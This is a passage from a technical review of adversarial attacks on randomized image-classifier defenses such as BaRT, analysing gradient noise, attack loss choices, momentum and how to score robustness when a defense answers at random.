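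Their attack cut the accuracy of their tuned Imagenette defense from 89.0% to 6.3%, while standard EOT left it at 70.8%. They computed one perturbation per image and scored it in ten runs with fresh random draws, so for most images a single perturbation worked against transform chains the attack had never sampled. Effective perturbations therefore existed for this defense, and standard EOT had mostly failed to find them. The result doesn't settle whether the same is true of BaRT on ImageNet, or how much computation an attacker needs to overcome the noise.

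### The bound and its assumptions

The attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that maximises the average loss over the random choices θ:

H(δ) = E[ L(f(t(x + δ; θ)), y) ]

Attacking this defense is similar to training a neural network. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the average loss over a large set of photos by using a few photos per step. The attacker raises the average loss over the random chains of transforms, using a few chains per step.

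Let σ² be an upper limit on the gradient variance, the mean squared distance between the gradient for one draw and the gradient of H. A standard result says that after T steps, the gap between the loss reached and the best possible loss is of the order

O( 1/T + σ/√T )

The first term is present even without noise, because the attack takes time to converge, and the second comes from the noise. Ignoring constants, a noise-free attack reduces its error to 0.01 in 100 steps. With σ = 10, the noise term is still 1 after 100 steps and takes a million steps to fall to 0.01.

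Averaging n draws per step divides σ by √n, so the noise term becomes σ/√(nT). This term depends only on the total number of gradients, nT, while the first term depends only on the number of steps, T. For a fixed amount of computation, the bound is therefore lower with many steps and few draws per step. Gao and colleagues also measure attack strength by steps times draws, which they consider fair when the attacker can't compute the draws in parallel.

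The bound assumes a smooth, convex problem, which for an attacker means a loss surface with a single hill, but a neural network's loss has many hills. Sitawarin and colleagues call the problem non-convex and constrained in their conference slides. The bound also applies to steps along the gradient itself, whereas the attack uses only the gradient's signs. It explains why noise slows an attack, but it can't be used to predict how many steps an attack on a particular barrage will need.

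The bound also can't show that a good perturbation exists. It only compares the attack with the best perturbation available, and if that one fools the classifier on only a few draws of the random transforms, even a perfect optimizer can do no better.

### Three ways to average

Standard EOT computes the loss for each transformed copy and then averages. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and pⱼ for the probability that copy j gives the correct class, this is

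H₁ = (1/n) · Σⱼ −ln pⱼ

The defense itself averages the probabilities before choosing a label. An attacker can copy that rule and take the loss of the average:

H₂ = −ln( (1/n) · Σⱼ pⱼ )

The loss that Sitawarin and colleagues chose averages the logits. If F is the list of mean logits over the n copies, the linear loss is the highest mean logit of any wrong class minus that of the correct class:

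H₃ = max over c ≠ y of F_c − F_y

EOT's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss, meaning that it equals the true value on average. The estimated gradient of H₂ is biased, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of logarithms. For example, suppose half of all draws give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The true value of H₂ is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, but estimates from single draws average 1.20. The bias shrinks as n grows.

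Sitawarin and colleagues describe the linear loss as unbiased because averaging and subtracting can happen in either order. This is strictly true only when the same wrong class has the highest mean logit in every sample.

Bias doesn't explain which loss works best, because standard EOT is unbiased and did worst. A better explanation is how much weight each loss gives to each draw. Take two classes and ten copies, and suppose that nine copies give the correct class a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0.10. The gradient of each loss is then a weighted sum of the ten copies' gradients. These weights follow from the formulas, up to a common factor:

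| Loss | Weight of each of the nine | Weight of the tenth | Share of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (standard EOT) | 0.01 | 0.90 | 91% |
| Loss of average probability | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 50% |
| Linear loss on average logits | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Under standard EOT, the attacker processes ten randomly transformed copies of the image but gets little more than the gradient of one, the copy that the perturbation already fools. The linear loss weights all ten equally. Sitawarin and colleagues leave out the softmax function for a related reason, which is that its gradients can vanish.

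They measured the losses on the tuned defense with different numbers of steps and draws. The table gives accuracy in percent. The bottom row includes a change to the network's skip connections, explained later in this section.

| Attack | 50 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 10 draws | 800 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 5 draws | 200 steps, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (standard EOT) | 82.3 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
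| Loss of average probability | 82.4 | 71.1 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Linear loss on average logits | 80.7 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 70.7 | 62.5 |
| Linear loss with skip-connection change | 80.1 | 63.8 | 51.7 | 66.9 | 59.6 |

After 50 steps, all four attacks had barely reduced accuracy from its clean level of 89%. Between 200 and 800 steps, standard EOT gained less than two points, while the attack in the bottom row gained twelve.

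Standard EOT also did no better with 20 draws per step than with five, although the extra draws should have helped if noise were its only problem. Part of the problem is probably that it maximises cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. Lowering the correct class's probability from 0.10 to 0.001 on an already fooled copy raises that copy's loss by 4.6. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 on another copy raises the loss by only 0.4, even though in a two-class problem only this second change alters the label.

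### One order for every draw in a step

The standard EOT attack drew a separate selection and order of transforms for each copy of the image, as the tuned defense does. In their other attacks, Sitawarin and colleagues drew a new selection and order at each step and used them for all ten copies. Each copy still got its own random strengths and its own choice of which transforms to skip.

This change alone lowered standard EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%. It also saves time because the program can apply each transform to all ten copies at once.

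Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the gain to gradient variance, which fell from 0.97 to 0.94. They computed it from the signs of the gradients, and the variance of numbers that are all +1 or −1 can't go much above 1, so even a small drop can matter. If the signs at one pixel value have mean m, their variance is 1 − m². Assuming few gradients are exactly zero, m², which measures how strongly the draws agree, rose from about 0.03 to 0.06. The attacker therefore needs about 16 draws instead of 32 before the noise in the mean is as small as the signal.

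However, some of that agreement is specific to the order the draws share. If both variance figures describe the same images, the total of 0.97 consists of 0.94 within a given order and 0.03 between orders. Averaging ten draws with independent orders estimates the overall average with an error variance of 0.97/10 = 0.097. If the draws share an order, the error variance is 0.03 + 0.94/10 = 0.124, because averaging within one order can't remove the differences between orders.

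By this reasoning, a shared order makes each step a noisier estimate of the gradient the attacker wants, so lower variance can't be the full explanation. Perhaps a step that works well against one order helps the attack more than one that compromises among ten, and the attack averages over orders over many steps. No experiment in the paper tests this.

Every attack except the standard EOT baseline used the shared order, so the baseline's weaker performance in the table above isn't all due to its loss function.

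### More weight on skip connections

Sitawarin and colleagues point out that a barrage behaves like an ensemble of a huge number of networks that share the same weights but apply different chains of transforms to the input. The attacker sees ten of these networks per step and needs a perturbation that works on the rest. Even a white-box attack on a barrage is therefore partly a transfer attack, like black-box attacks that use a substitute model.

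They tried four techniques from research on transfer attacks. Only the skip gradient method (SGM) helped in every setting. It relies on the structure of a ResNet, which consists of blocks that add a correction r to their input z:

output = z + r(z)

The plain z is the skip connection. In a one-dimensional version, the gradient through the block is 1 + r′(z), and SGM replaces it with 1 + 0.5 · r′(z). The tuned defense uses a 34-layer ResNet, which has 16 such blocks. SGM reduces the weight of a gradient path that goes through the correction r(z) in all 16 blocks to 1/65,536 of its original value, and leaves the path that uses every skip connection unchanged.

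SGM deliberately produces an inaccurate gradient. According to its inventors, the skip paths preserve low-level information that transfers better between networks. Sitawarin and colleagues found that SGM also lowered the gradient variance, and that its benefit grew from 0.6 points after 50 attack steps to 6.6 after 800.

Momentum boosting, which carries part of the previous steps' gradients forward, was one of the techniques that failed. It did slightly better than the plain linear loss after 50 steps (78.5% versus 80.7%, where lower is better) but much worse after 800 (65.3% versus 58.3%). This is surprising because a different form of momentum was the most effective part of the final attack.

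### Aggregated momentum

With momentum, the attacker moves the image along a running total of gradients called the velocity, v. At each step, the attacker shrinks the old velocity by a factor μ and adds the new gradient. Gradients that keep pointing the same way accumulate, while random errors partly cancel.

A larger μ gives older gradients more weight. With μ = 0.9, the velocity is as steady as an equal average of 19 gradients, and with μ = 0.99, as steady as an equal average of 199. If each step uses ten new draws, μ = 0.99 therefore steadies the velocity about as much as averaging almost 2,000 draws would. But the older gradients were computed on an image that has since changed.

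Sitawarin and colleagues found that high values of μ worked best, but that the right value varied with the transforms and the dataset. They therefore switched to aggregated momentum (AggMo), an existing method that keeps B velocities with different constants and moves along their average:

v_b ← μ_b · v_b + Ĝ  for b = 1, …, B

x ← x + (γ/B) · Σ v_b

Ĝ is the sign of the gradient and γ is the step size. Suppose that an attack uses three constants, 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and that the gradient at one pixel value has the wrong sign in the third of four steps:

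| Step | Sign | Velocity, μ = 0 | Velocity, μ = 0.5 | Velocity, μ = 0.9 | Movement in units of γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.90 | +1.47 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.25 | 0.71 | −0.18 |
| 4 | +1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.64 | +1.17 |

Without momentum, the third step would have undone a full earlier step, but with AggMo it sets the attack back by less than a fifth of a step. The real attack used six velocities, and using four or more gave the same result.

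### The complete algorithm

Sitawarin and colleagues combine these parts as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget and set all velocities to zero.
2. Draw one selection and order of transforms, then draw separate strengths and skips for each of the ten copies.
3. Run the transformed copies through the network, average their logits and compute the linear loss.
4. Compute the gradient back to the original pixels, halving the contribution of each residual correction on the way.
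5. Keep only the sign of each gradient value.
6. Update the velocities and move the image along their average.
7. Move any pixel value that has left the budget back to its edge, and return to step 2.

The published listing leaves out step 7, but the budget requires it. Step 5 gives every iteration the same influence on the velocities, however extreme its gradient. In slides for an earlier workshop, Sitawarin and colleagues recommend clipping gradients for a similar reason, to remove outliers and lower the variance.

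### Which parts did the work

Sitawarin and colleagues also report results for the attack without some of its parts. The figures are again percent accuracy for the tuned Imagenette defense.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0 |
| Standard EOT | 70.8 |
| Standard EOT with a shared order | 51.4 |
| Linear loss and SGM, no momentum | 51 |
| AggMo without the new loss | 23 |
| Full attack | 6.3 |

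Momentum made the largest difference. Adding AggMo to the linear loss and SGM cut accuracy by about 45 points, while adding the new loss to AggMo cut it by about 17. Without the new loss, the attack also took much longer to reach its final level.

AggMo's success is the best evidence that noise was an optimization problem. AggMo uses no information about the transforms and only makes better use of gradients the attacker already has. If those gradients had no common direction, accumulating them would have produced just more noise.

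The contribution of the linear loss is harder to judge. Without momentum, the linear loss and SGM together did no better than standard EOT when both attacks used a shared order. But the 51.4% accuracy under EOT may come from a longer attack, since the attack on average probabilities also used a shared order and still left 65% accuracy after 800 steps. Testing every combination of the parts for the same number of steps would show how much each contributes.

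A poster by Sitawarin and colleagues describes attack strength as strongly correlated with gradient variance. But the correlation is based on a handful of attacks, and AggMo, which strengthened the attack most, doesn't change the variance of the individual gradients.

### What the noise costs the attacker

On a network without randomness, ten steps of PGD usually come close to the best known attack. With the tuned barrage, the network's accuracy under attack began to level off only after more than 1,000 steps of ten random draws each, so the noise raised the number of gradients needed from ten to over 10,000. In their slides, Sitawarin and colleagues advise using at least a few thousand steps.

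BaRT's designers used up to 40 steps with 40 random draws each, or 1,600 gradients per image. Their longest attack on the version with a single chain of transforms per prediction used 5,200. The 2022 attack used at least six times as many gradients as the 1,600-gradient attack. But more computation alone wouldn't have been enough, since standard EOT still left the tuned defense with 71.7% accuracy after 8,000 gradients.

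NVIDIA compares BaRT to cryptography, where the aim is to make an attack require too much computation to attempt. Liu, DiValentin and colleagues, in a 2024 paper on ensembles of input transformations, also credit BaRT with the idea that a large barrage makes the search require more computation. NVIDIA reports that applying several transforms took a few hundred milliseconds per image. At 0.3 seconds per draw, 10,000 draws run one after another take 50 minutes and 30,000 take two and a half hours, not counting the backward pass. Processing draws in batches would reduce that time, and even a few hours per image is far less than breaking a cipher would take.

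The comparison with cryptography would hold only if the effort needed for an attack rose steeply with the number of transforms in the chain. BaRT's gradient measurements offer limited evidence of how fast it might rise.

### BaRT's cosine similarities, read again

With ten transforms, successive gradients, each averaged over 40 draws, had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.016. Raff and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients held almost no usable information. In a simple model, however, an attack can succeed with the same average similarity.

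As an illustration, suppose that every gradient estimate is the sum of a constant signal and independent noise. Let s be the length of the signal and ν the typical length of the noise. In a space of many dimensions, two such estimates have a cosine similarity of about

s² / (s² + ν²)

Setting this to 0.016 makes ν² about 62 times s². The similarity between the signal and the average of N estimates is then

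s / √(s² + ν²/N)

The table gives the results, along with the share of correct signs if the gradient values are roughly normally distributed.

| Estimates averaged | Similarity to the signal | Correct signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 92% |

A single gradient estimate is almost useless, but a hundred combined point mostly in the right direction. Momentum can combine that many across steps without extra random draws. On this reading, the BaRT paper measured the noise in each step and concluded too much from it about what many steps could achieve.

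In the model, an attacker must average 14 estimates with five transforms, 28 with seven and 62 with ten before the noise is no larger than the signal. The number roughly doubles every two to three transforms. At that rate, 20 transforms would require about 19 times as many estimates as ten. This growth is exponential, but with a small base, and a chain of 20 transforms would also damage the picture more.

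All this assumes that there is a signal, and 0.016 may not be evidence of one. It is well above the chance level of 0.002, but that level applies only if all 150,528 gradient values are independent, and blurs make neighbouring values alike. With about 2,500 independent dimensions, chance alone would produce 0.016. An image of this size would have roughly that many if the gradient varied only between patches of about 8 by 8 pixels in each colour channel.

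The spread of the measurements, like the other published figures, doesn't show whether there is a weak signal or none. The standard deviation was 0.013, about four fifths of the mean, compared with about three quarters expected from chance alone. A constant signal in 150,528 independent dimensions would give a much smaller spread. But the highest similarity, 0.145, is far above what chance would produce in 2,500 dimensions, and a signal that varied between images and steps could account for both the spread and the high values.

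The imitation networks' faulty gradients may have weakened a signal that exact gradients would have shown, so even a finding of pure chance would apply to the original attack and not necessarily to the defense.

### Noise and accuracy pull in opposite directions

A defender might respond by making the transforms more random. Gao and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the training the defense needs. To stay accurate, the network has to learn to give the same answer whichever transforms are drawn. But if it learned to do this perfectly, its gradients would no longer depend on the draw either, and the attacker would face no noise.

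The proof uses a toy problem with one-dimensional inputs. The two classes follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred on −1 and +1, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign of the input. The defense adds random noise with a mean of 1, which shifts the inputs as well as spreading them out. Retraining moves the decision boundary to correct for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws of the noise then removes the remaining randomness.

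Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that are still classified correctly under attack. Their formulas give the following percentages for a budget of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, values chosen here for illustration.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
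| Noise, no retraining | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Robust accuracy rises when the defense adds noise and falls back as the classifier adapts to it, consistent with the theorem. But the middle columns show that, in this example, noise never increases the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. The ratio rises only because the classifier makes more mistakes before any attack.

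In one dimension the best perturbation is obvious, so the attacker in the toy problem doesn't need a search that gradient noise could disrupt. The toy problem therefore concerns the robustness that remains after the attacker has solved the optimization problem. A real barrage may still be harder to attack because the search takes thousands of steps, but that search is likely to get shorter as the network handles the transforms better.

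### Attacks without sampling noise

For simple kinds of randomness, an attacker may not need to sample. *May the Noise be with you* (2023) attacks a network that adds Gaussian noise in its first layer. The attack uses a formula for the average loss and its gradient, so it has no sampling error. A single gradient step exposed a weakness on MNIST at both noise levels tested.

That is a small test on easy images, and the method requires a formula for the average. Such a formula exists for Gaussian noise in one layer, but almost certainly not for a random sequence of swirls, crops and JPEG compression followed by a deep network, so attacks on a barrage still have to rely on sampling.

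The defense in *Faults That Fortify* (2026) uses randomness only during training, when it lowers the graphics processor's voltage to cause random errors. Its predictions are not random, so its protection doesn't depend on gradient noise at prediction time, and an evaluator can attack the finished network with ordinary PGD.

### How to tell weak signal from no signal

The test that takes the least compute doesn't require an attack. A researcher could compute many gradient estimates for one image, with ten transforms and exact gradients, and compare the averages of two separate groups. The similarity should rise from 0.016 for single estimates to about 0.62 for averages of 100 if the illustration above is right, and should not rise if the 0.016 is pure chance. The researcher should also record the sign of each similarity, because chance similarities average to zero, and the absolute values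 in BaRT's table hide this.

A second test would remove the randomness from the search. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends evaluating a deterministic counterpart alongside any random defense. For a barrage, that could mean freezing 1,000 random chains and treating their average output as one classifier. The attacker can then compute its gradient without sampling noise and run PGD on it as on any other network, although each step requires computing 1,000 gradients.

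The decisive test would be how well the resulting perturbations work against new chains. If they work against both the frozen set and new chains, suitable perturbations exist and the noise only made them hard to find. If they work against small frozen sets but not new chains, and even the frozen classifier becomes hard to fool as the set grows, that would support Raff and colleagues. A failed attack on the frozen set would be weaker evidence, because PGD can get stuck even without gradient noise.

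Researchers could run the full 2022 attack on BaRT itself with chains of k transforms, for k from one to ten, and continue each run until accuracy stops falling. The number of steps this takes would show how quickly the search gets longer as k increases. The remaining accuracy would show how much of the protection does not come from making the search harder.

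## What counts as fooling a classifier that answers at random?

Two evaluators can run the same attack on the same random transform defense and still report different robustness. The defense may label an attacked image correctly on one call and wrongly on the next, so each evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure.

### Three measures on the same four images

Let p be the probability that the defense labels a particular image correctly on one call. Evaluators turn p into a score in three ways:

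- Expected accuracy is the average of p over all test images.
- Repeat accuracy is the share of images that the defense labels correctly on every one of N calls. If the calls are independent, the chance for one image is pᴺ.
- Averaged accuracy is the share of images that the defense would label correctly if it combined the outputs for an unlimited number of copies. That label no longer changes from call to call.

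The table applies all three criteria to four images. In these examples, there are two classes and each call uses one transformed copy. The averaged label is decided by majority vote, so it is correct whenever p is above 0.5.

| Image | Chance of a correct label on one call | Chance of ten correct labels in ten calls | Averaged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.90 | correct |
| B | 0.90 | 0.35 | correct |
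| C | 0.60 | 0.006 | correct |
| D | 0.40 | 0.0001 | wrong |
| Score for all four | 72% | 31% | 75% |

For a defense without randomness, every p is 0 or 1 and the three scores are equal.

The measures also require different attacks. An attacker has to push p below 0.5 to change the averaged label, but one who has ten tries and needs only one success already has a 97% chance at p = 0.7.

Sitawarin and colleagues report expected accuracy, averaged over ten runs. They acknowledge that counting an attack as successful if it causes a single mistake in several tries may be more realistic in some settings. They leave that case out, partly because the best attack for it would be very different from EOT, which optimizes for the average.

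Expected accuracy does not determine how many images a defense labels correctly on every one of several calls. The tuned Imagenette defense labelled 89% of clean images correctly on average. If every image had an 89% chance of being labelled correctly on each call, only 31% of the images would be labelled correctly on all ten calls. If the defense were always right on 89% of the images and always wrong on the rest, that figure would be 89%.

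### Attacks that stop at a lucky miss

The AutoAttack suite runs several attacks on each image and usually ends each one as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. This saves time on an ordinary network, which will make the same mistake whenever it is given that image again. On a random classifier, the mistake may come from one unlucky draw of the transforms, and the attack then stops with an image that the defense usually labels correctly.

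Sitawarin and colleagues ran AutoAttack in two modes on their tuned Imagenette defense and scored it in two ways. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| AutoAttack mode | One mistake at any point counts | Final images scored on fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with EOT over 10 draws | 77.3 | 85.5 |
| Random, with EOT over 20 draws | 83.8 | 88.6 |

AutoAttack's random mode, which is meant for defenses like this one, produced images that were barely harder than clean ones on fresh draws of the transforms. In the standard mode, AutoAttack recorded a mistake on 22.7% of the images, but the error rate on fresh draws was 14.5%. Even if all those errors fell on the images with a recorded mistake, those images fooled the classifier on at most 64% of fresh draws on average.

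Sitawarin and colleagues attribute AutoAttack's weakness partly to early stopping. That can't be the main reason, because AutoAttack never recorded a mistake on 77.3% of the images and so never stopped early on them. Under the stricter scoring on fresh draws, standard EOT reduced accuracy to 70.8% and their own attack reduced it to 6.3%, so AutoAttack's search was also too weak.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traces the same fault to how AutoAttack picks its final image. The paper's fix is to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one that the defense classifies correctly least often. Before the fix, the defenses were more accurate against AutoAttack than against PGD with 20 steps and ten draws per step. Afterwards, the two attacks gave similar results.

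AutoAttack can also fail when randomness hides another weakness. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it briefly. This front end was fully differentiable but still masked the gradients. They then combined three such models into an ensemble that picks one at random at each call. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 images with a budget of 8/255.

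| Model | Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | The same plus Square Attack | Images made without the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Random ensemble of three | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, exposed the single network's weakness but had almost no effect on the ensemble. The ensemble was about as easy to fool as the single network, but its randomness stopped Square Attack from revealing this. AutoAttack's random mode omits Square Attack, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add it.

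Randomness alone did not make AutoAttack fail. When Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles from three different adversarially trained architectures without front ends, their accuracy under AutoAttack was 29% to 47%, slightly below the average for the individual networks under PGD. They note that RobustBench, the leaderboard built on AutoAttack, does not accept random models. AutoAttack gives only an easily missed warning when it detects a random model.

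Researchers still use the random mode. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a new random defense on CIFAR-10 has 76.6% accuracy under the random mode and 81.8% under Square Attack. The paper cites the higher accuracy under Square Attack as evidence against gradient masking. This is poor evidence when the defense is random, because randomness weakens Square Attack whether or not gradients are masked.

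### Too few copies to judge a borderline image

Luck can also make a defense look broken. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) studied a defense that cleans an image with an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural a picture looks. The defense takes 1,500 small random steps towards more natural pictures, repeats this for many copies of the image, and averages the classifier's logits over the cleaned copies.

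Hill and colleagues argue that a fair test must target the averaged classifier, which is deterministic even though each cleaned copy is random. Other evaluations had used one copy or the 10 to 30 copies that the attacker samples per step. Hill and colleagues found many images whose label varied from call to call with about ten copies, but which the defense labelled correctly every time with about 150.

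Repeated checking during an attack makes the problem worse. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.3 logits on average, and the lead varies between copies with a standard deviation of 1. The average lead over ten copies is negative 17% of the time. An evaluator who checks the label at each of 50 attack steps is almost certain to see a mistake, even if the attack changes nothing. With 150 copies, the chance of seeing any mistake in 50 checks is about 0.6%.

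Their own evaluation checks each possible success twice:

1. At every attack step, the program computes the gradient and a provisional label from 15 copies.
2. If the provisional label is wrong, the program classifies the image again with 150 copies.
3. The attack succeeds only if the second label is also wrong. Otherwise it continues.

The defense kept 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255. Hill and colleagues say that some successes in their longest attacks were probably due to luck, even with 150 copies.

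Their argument is sound if the deployed system also averages about 150 copies. If it uses 15 to save time, its users get the noisier classifier, and the accuracy measured with the larger average doesn't apply to it.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) separates making adversarial images from scoring them. For an energy-based defense, scoring a saved image takes 27 seconds, while a full evaluation takes 13 minutes. Scoring saved images from DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion purification, gave much higher accuracy than originally reported. Some of the attack's recorded successes were therefore luck, though they would still count for an attacker who needs to fool the classifier only once.

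Unlucky sampling cannot explain the result for the tuned Imagenette barrage. Its expected accuracy is 6.3%, so at most 12.7% of the images can have a p of 0.5 or more. Averaged accuracy is therefore unlikely to be much above 13%, and repeat accuracy cannot exceed 6.3%.

### The attacker who keeps asking

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues based a threat model on repeat accuracy in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. The attacker submits the same image repeatedly, sees only the label, and succeeds if the classifier makes one mistake. Repetition helps only against random defenses, because a deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time. They call the attacker's advantage the Nag Factor, after research on children who nag their parents until they get what they want.

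The paper compares a random classifier with a copy whose random seed is fixed, so that it makes the same random choices at every call. Before anyone knows the seed, both have the same chance p of labelling an image correctly. The chance of being correct on all N calls is pᴺ for the random version but still p for the fixed version. The paper presents this as a guarantee, but it holds only on average. For an image with p = 0.9, one seed in ten makes the fixed version wrong on every call, while the random version still has a 35% chance of being correct on all of ten calls.

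To measure the effect, Lucas and colleagues used randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results so that each prediction used n copies. The random version did worse than the fixed version against a repeating attacker at every n they tried, including the 100 copies that the designers of smoothing used. The test images had no adversarial perturbation, so the attacker relied on ordinary mistakes. Starting from an adversarial image should make repetition more effective.

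### Fixing the seed

Random defenses might still be worth using despite this drawback if randomness protected them against a white-box attacker. Lucas and colleagues ran PGD against random and fixed versions of three defenses on CIFAR-10.

Randomized smoothing with fixed noise had the same accuracy under attack as the version with fresh noise once the defense used about five noisy copies of the image. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from combining predictions for several points near the image. But the fixed version loses smoothing's formal guarantee, which depends on fresh noise.

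The random and fixed versions of an energy-based defense gave nearly identical results with one, two or five parallel copies, at all four perturbation sizes tested.

The diffusion defense DiffPure gave a less tidy result:

| Noise in DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Same seed at every call | 67% |
| Two seeds in alternation | 83% |
| New random noise at every call | 88% |

Rotating just three seeds gave the same accuracy as using new noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the fixed version keeps about three quarters of the random version's robustness. But a drop of 21 points is large, and a defender could cite it as evidence that randomness helps.

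Another explanation for the quick recovery with three seeds is that the attack probably handled the switching between noise patterns badly. Three patterns should add little real protection, because an attacker who knows them can compute the gradient for each and average them, which takes only three times the computation. Later work used much heavier attacks on diffusion purification, so all three figures may be too high.

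Lucas and colleagues quote Raff's argument for randomness but did not test BaRT. Their results may not carry over to it, because the random part of all three defenses they tested is added noise. A barrage with a fixed seed and one copy per call would apply a single known chain of transforms, which Raff and colleagues already expect an attacker to defeat. A fixed seed with many different chains would better test whether a barrage needs fresh randomness.

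### Can defenders remove the advantage of repetition?

Defenders can average over more transformed copies of the image at each call. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of getting the correct label, and the defense takes a majority vote between two classes.

| Copies per call | Correct on one call | Correct on all ten calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 21 | 83% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 81% |
| 501 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

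Taking a majority vote over many randomly transformed copies works for most images but never for all. If each copy has a 51% chance of being classified correctly, a vote over 501 copies gives the correct label on 67% of single calls, but ten calls in a row are all correct only 2% of the time. Such borderline images explain how an attacker who repeats calls could still gain against smoothing with 100 copies.

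Gao and colleagues used 500 copies per prediction in their main experiments, while Sitawarin and colleagues used 20. At 0.3 seconds per copy, a barrage with 500 copies would take two and a half minutes of computing per picture. Averaging over many copies also removes the noise that hinders query attacks, so the attacker doesn't have to average it out.

Query limits reduce N. An attacker needs 1/(1 − p) tries on average, which is ten at p = 0.9 and 1,000 at p = 0.999, so a limit of 20 tries would stop most attacks at p = 0.999 but few at p = 0.9. A service could also store its answer to each picture and reuse it when the same picture comes back, but an attacker could get around an exact match by changing one pixel value by 1/255. An attacker with 100 different pictures, each with p = 0.9, doesn't need to repeat any of them, since about ten will get through on the first try.

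A secret seed makes the answers repeatable without revealing the random choices. *ADS-C* (2026), which protects classifiers from being copied through their answers, uses a fixed seed to make one random choice per input. Repeating a query then gives the attacker nothing new, but any input that gets a wrong answer gets it every time. If a barrage derived its choices from the exact picture, changing one pixel value would trigger a fresh draw and bring back the Nag Factor. If it used the same choices for every picture, small changes would no longer trigger a fresh draw, but query attacks would face no noise.

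*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) proposes a stronger secret for files, a fixed key that encrypts the data before classification. The encryption is meant to stop attacks prepared on other models. The classifier presumably has to train on data encrypted with that key, so replacing a leaked key would mean retraining. A barrage can change its seed without retraining, because its network has learned to handle many chains of transforms.

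A secret seed does not stop an attack that works on most random draws. The seed is itself one more random draw, so the expected accuracy of the tuned Imagenette defense under the strongest attack would still be 6.3%.

### What an evaluation should report

The right measure depends on what a failure costs each side. Repeat accuracy suits a content filter that lets people try again for free. Expected accuracy is better where the attacker gets one chance, for example because a failed attempt leads to a ban. Averaged accuracy is useful for research, because it separates the effect of a perturbation from the luck of a draw. An evaluation of a random defense can cover all three if it reports the following:

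- **The system as deployed.** This includes the number of copies per call, the decision rule, whether the random choices change between calls, and how many tries the attacker gets.
- **The estimated p for each image, clean and attacked.** Evaluators should save the final images and score them on fresh draws. Ten runs are enough for a good average but not for repeat accuracy, since an image with p = 0.9 has a 35% chance of passing all ten. With 1,000 images, 100 runs and 20 copies, scoring takes two million network calls. An attack with 1,000 steps of ten draws takes ten million, each with a gradient.
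- **An attack suited to the measure.** An attack on repeat accuracy should look for any perturbation that sometimes works, while EOT looks for one that works on average.
- **Results for a fixed-seed version.** Lucas and colleagues recommend this partly because it allows brute-force checks. They search a grid of points in one to six dimensions around an image and compare the result with PGD in the same space. On a network with discontinuous activations, one PGD run found 63% of the images known to be vulnerable and the grid found 95%, a clear sign of masked gradients.
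- **A test of the attack itself.** Zhang and colleagues describe a method that retrains the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. An attack that fails to find these is too weak. Passing the test does not prove that the attack is strong enough for the original defense.
- **The uncertainty from both draws and images.** The 95% interval for the tuned defense's clean accuracy, 89.0% plus or minus 0.3 points, comes from ten runs on the same 1,000 images. Choosing a different 1,000 images would add an uncertainty of about two points either way.

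The computation required often limits the number of images tested. *ADBM* (2024) estimates that a reliable attack on the original DiffPure takes 400,000 calls to the diffusion network per image, or 400 million for a test set of 1,000.

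## How much robustness remains under the strongest known attack?

Raff and colleagues set BaRT's transforms by eye, so the re-test of BaRT left open whether the idea might work with better settings. Sitawarin and colleagues searched for the strongest barrage they could find and then attacked it. The 6.3% accuracy on Imagenette under attack is therefore for a tuned defense, not BaRT.

### The search for a better barrage

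They started with 33 types of transform, 21 from BaRT and 12 new ones, such as edge detection and motion blur. For each type they tuned one number, either the strength, if it was adjustable (as with noise), or the probability of applying the transform (as with a horizontal flip).

Testing just two values for each of the 33 numbers would take 8.6 billion trials, or about a million years at an hour per trial. The team used Bayesian optimization instead. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts which untried settings will do well, and tests those next. Each trial had two steps:

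1. Train a network with the proposed settings on a fifth of the Imagenette training images.
2. Attack 200 images with 100 steps of ten random draws each, and record the accuracy.

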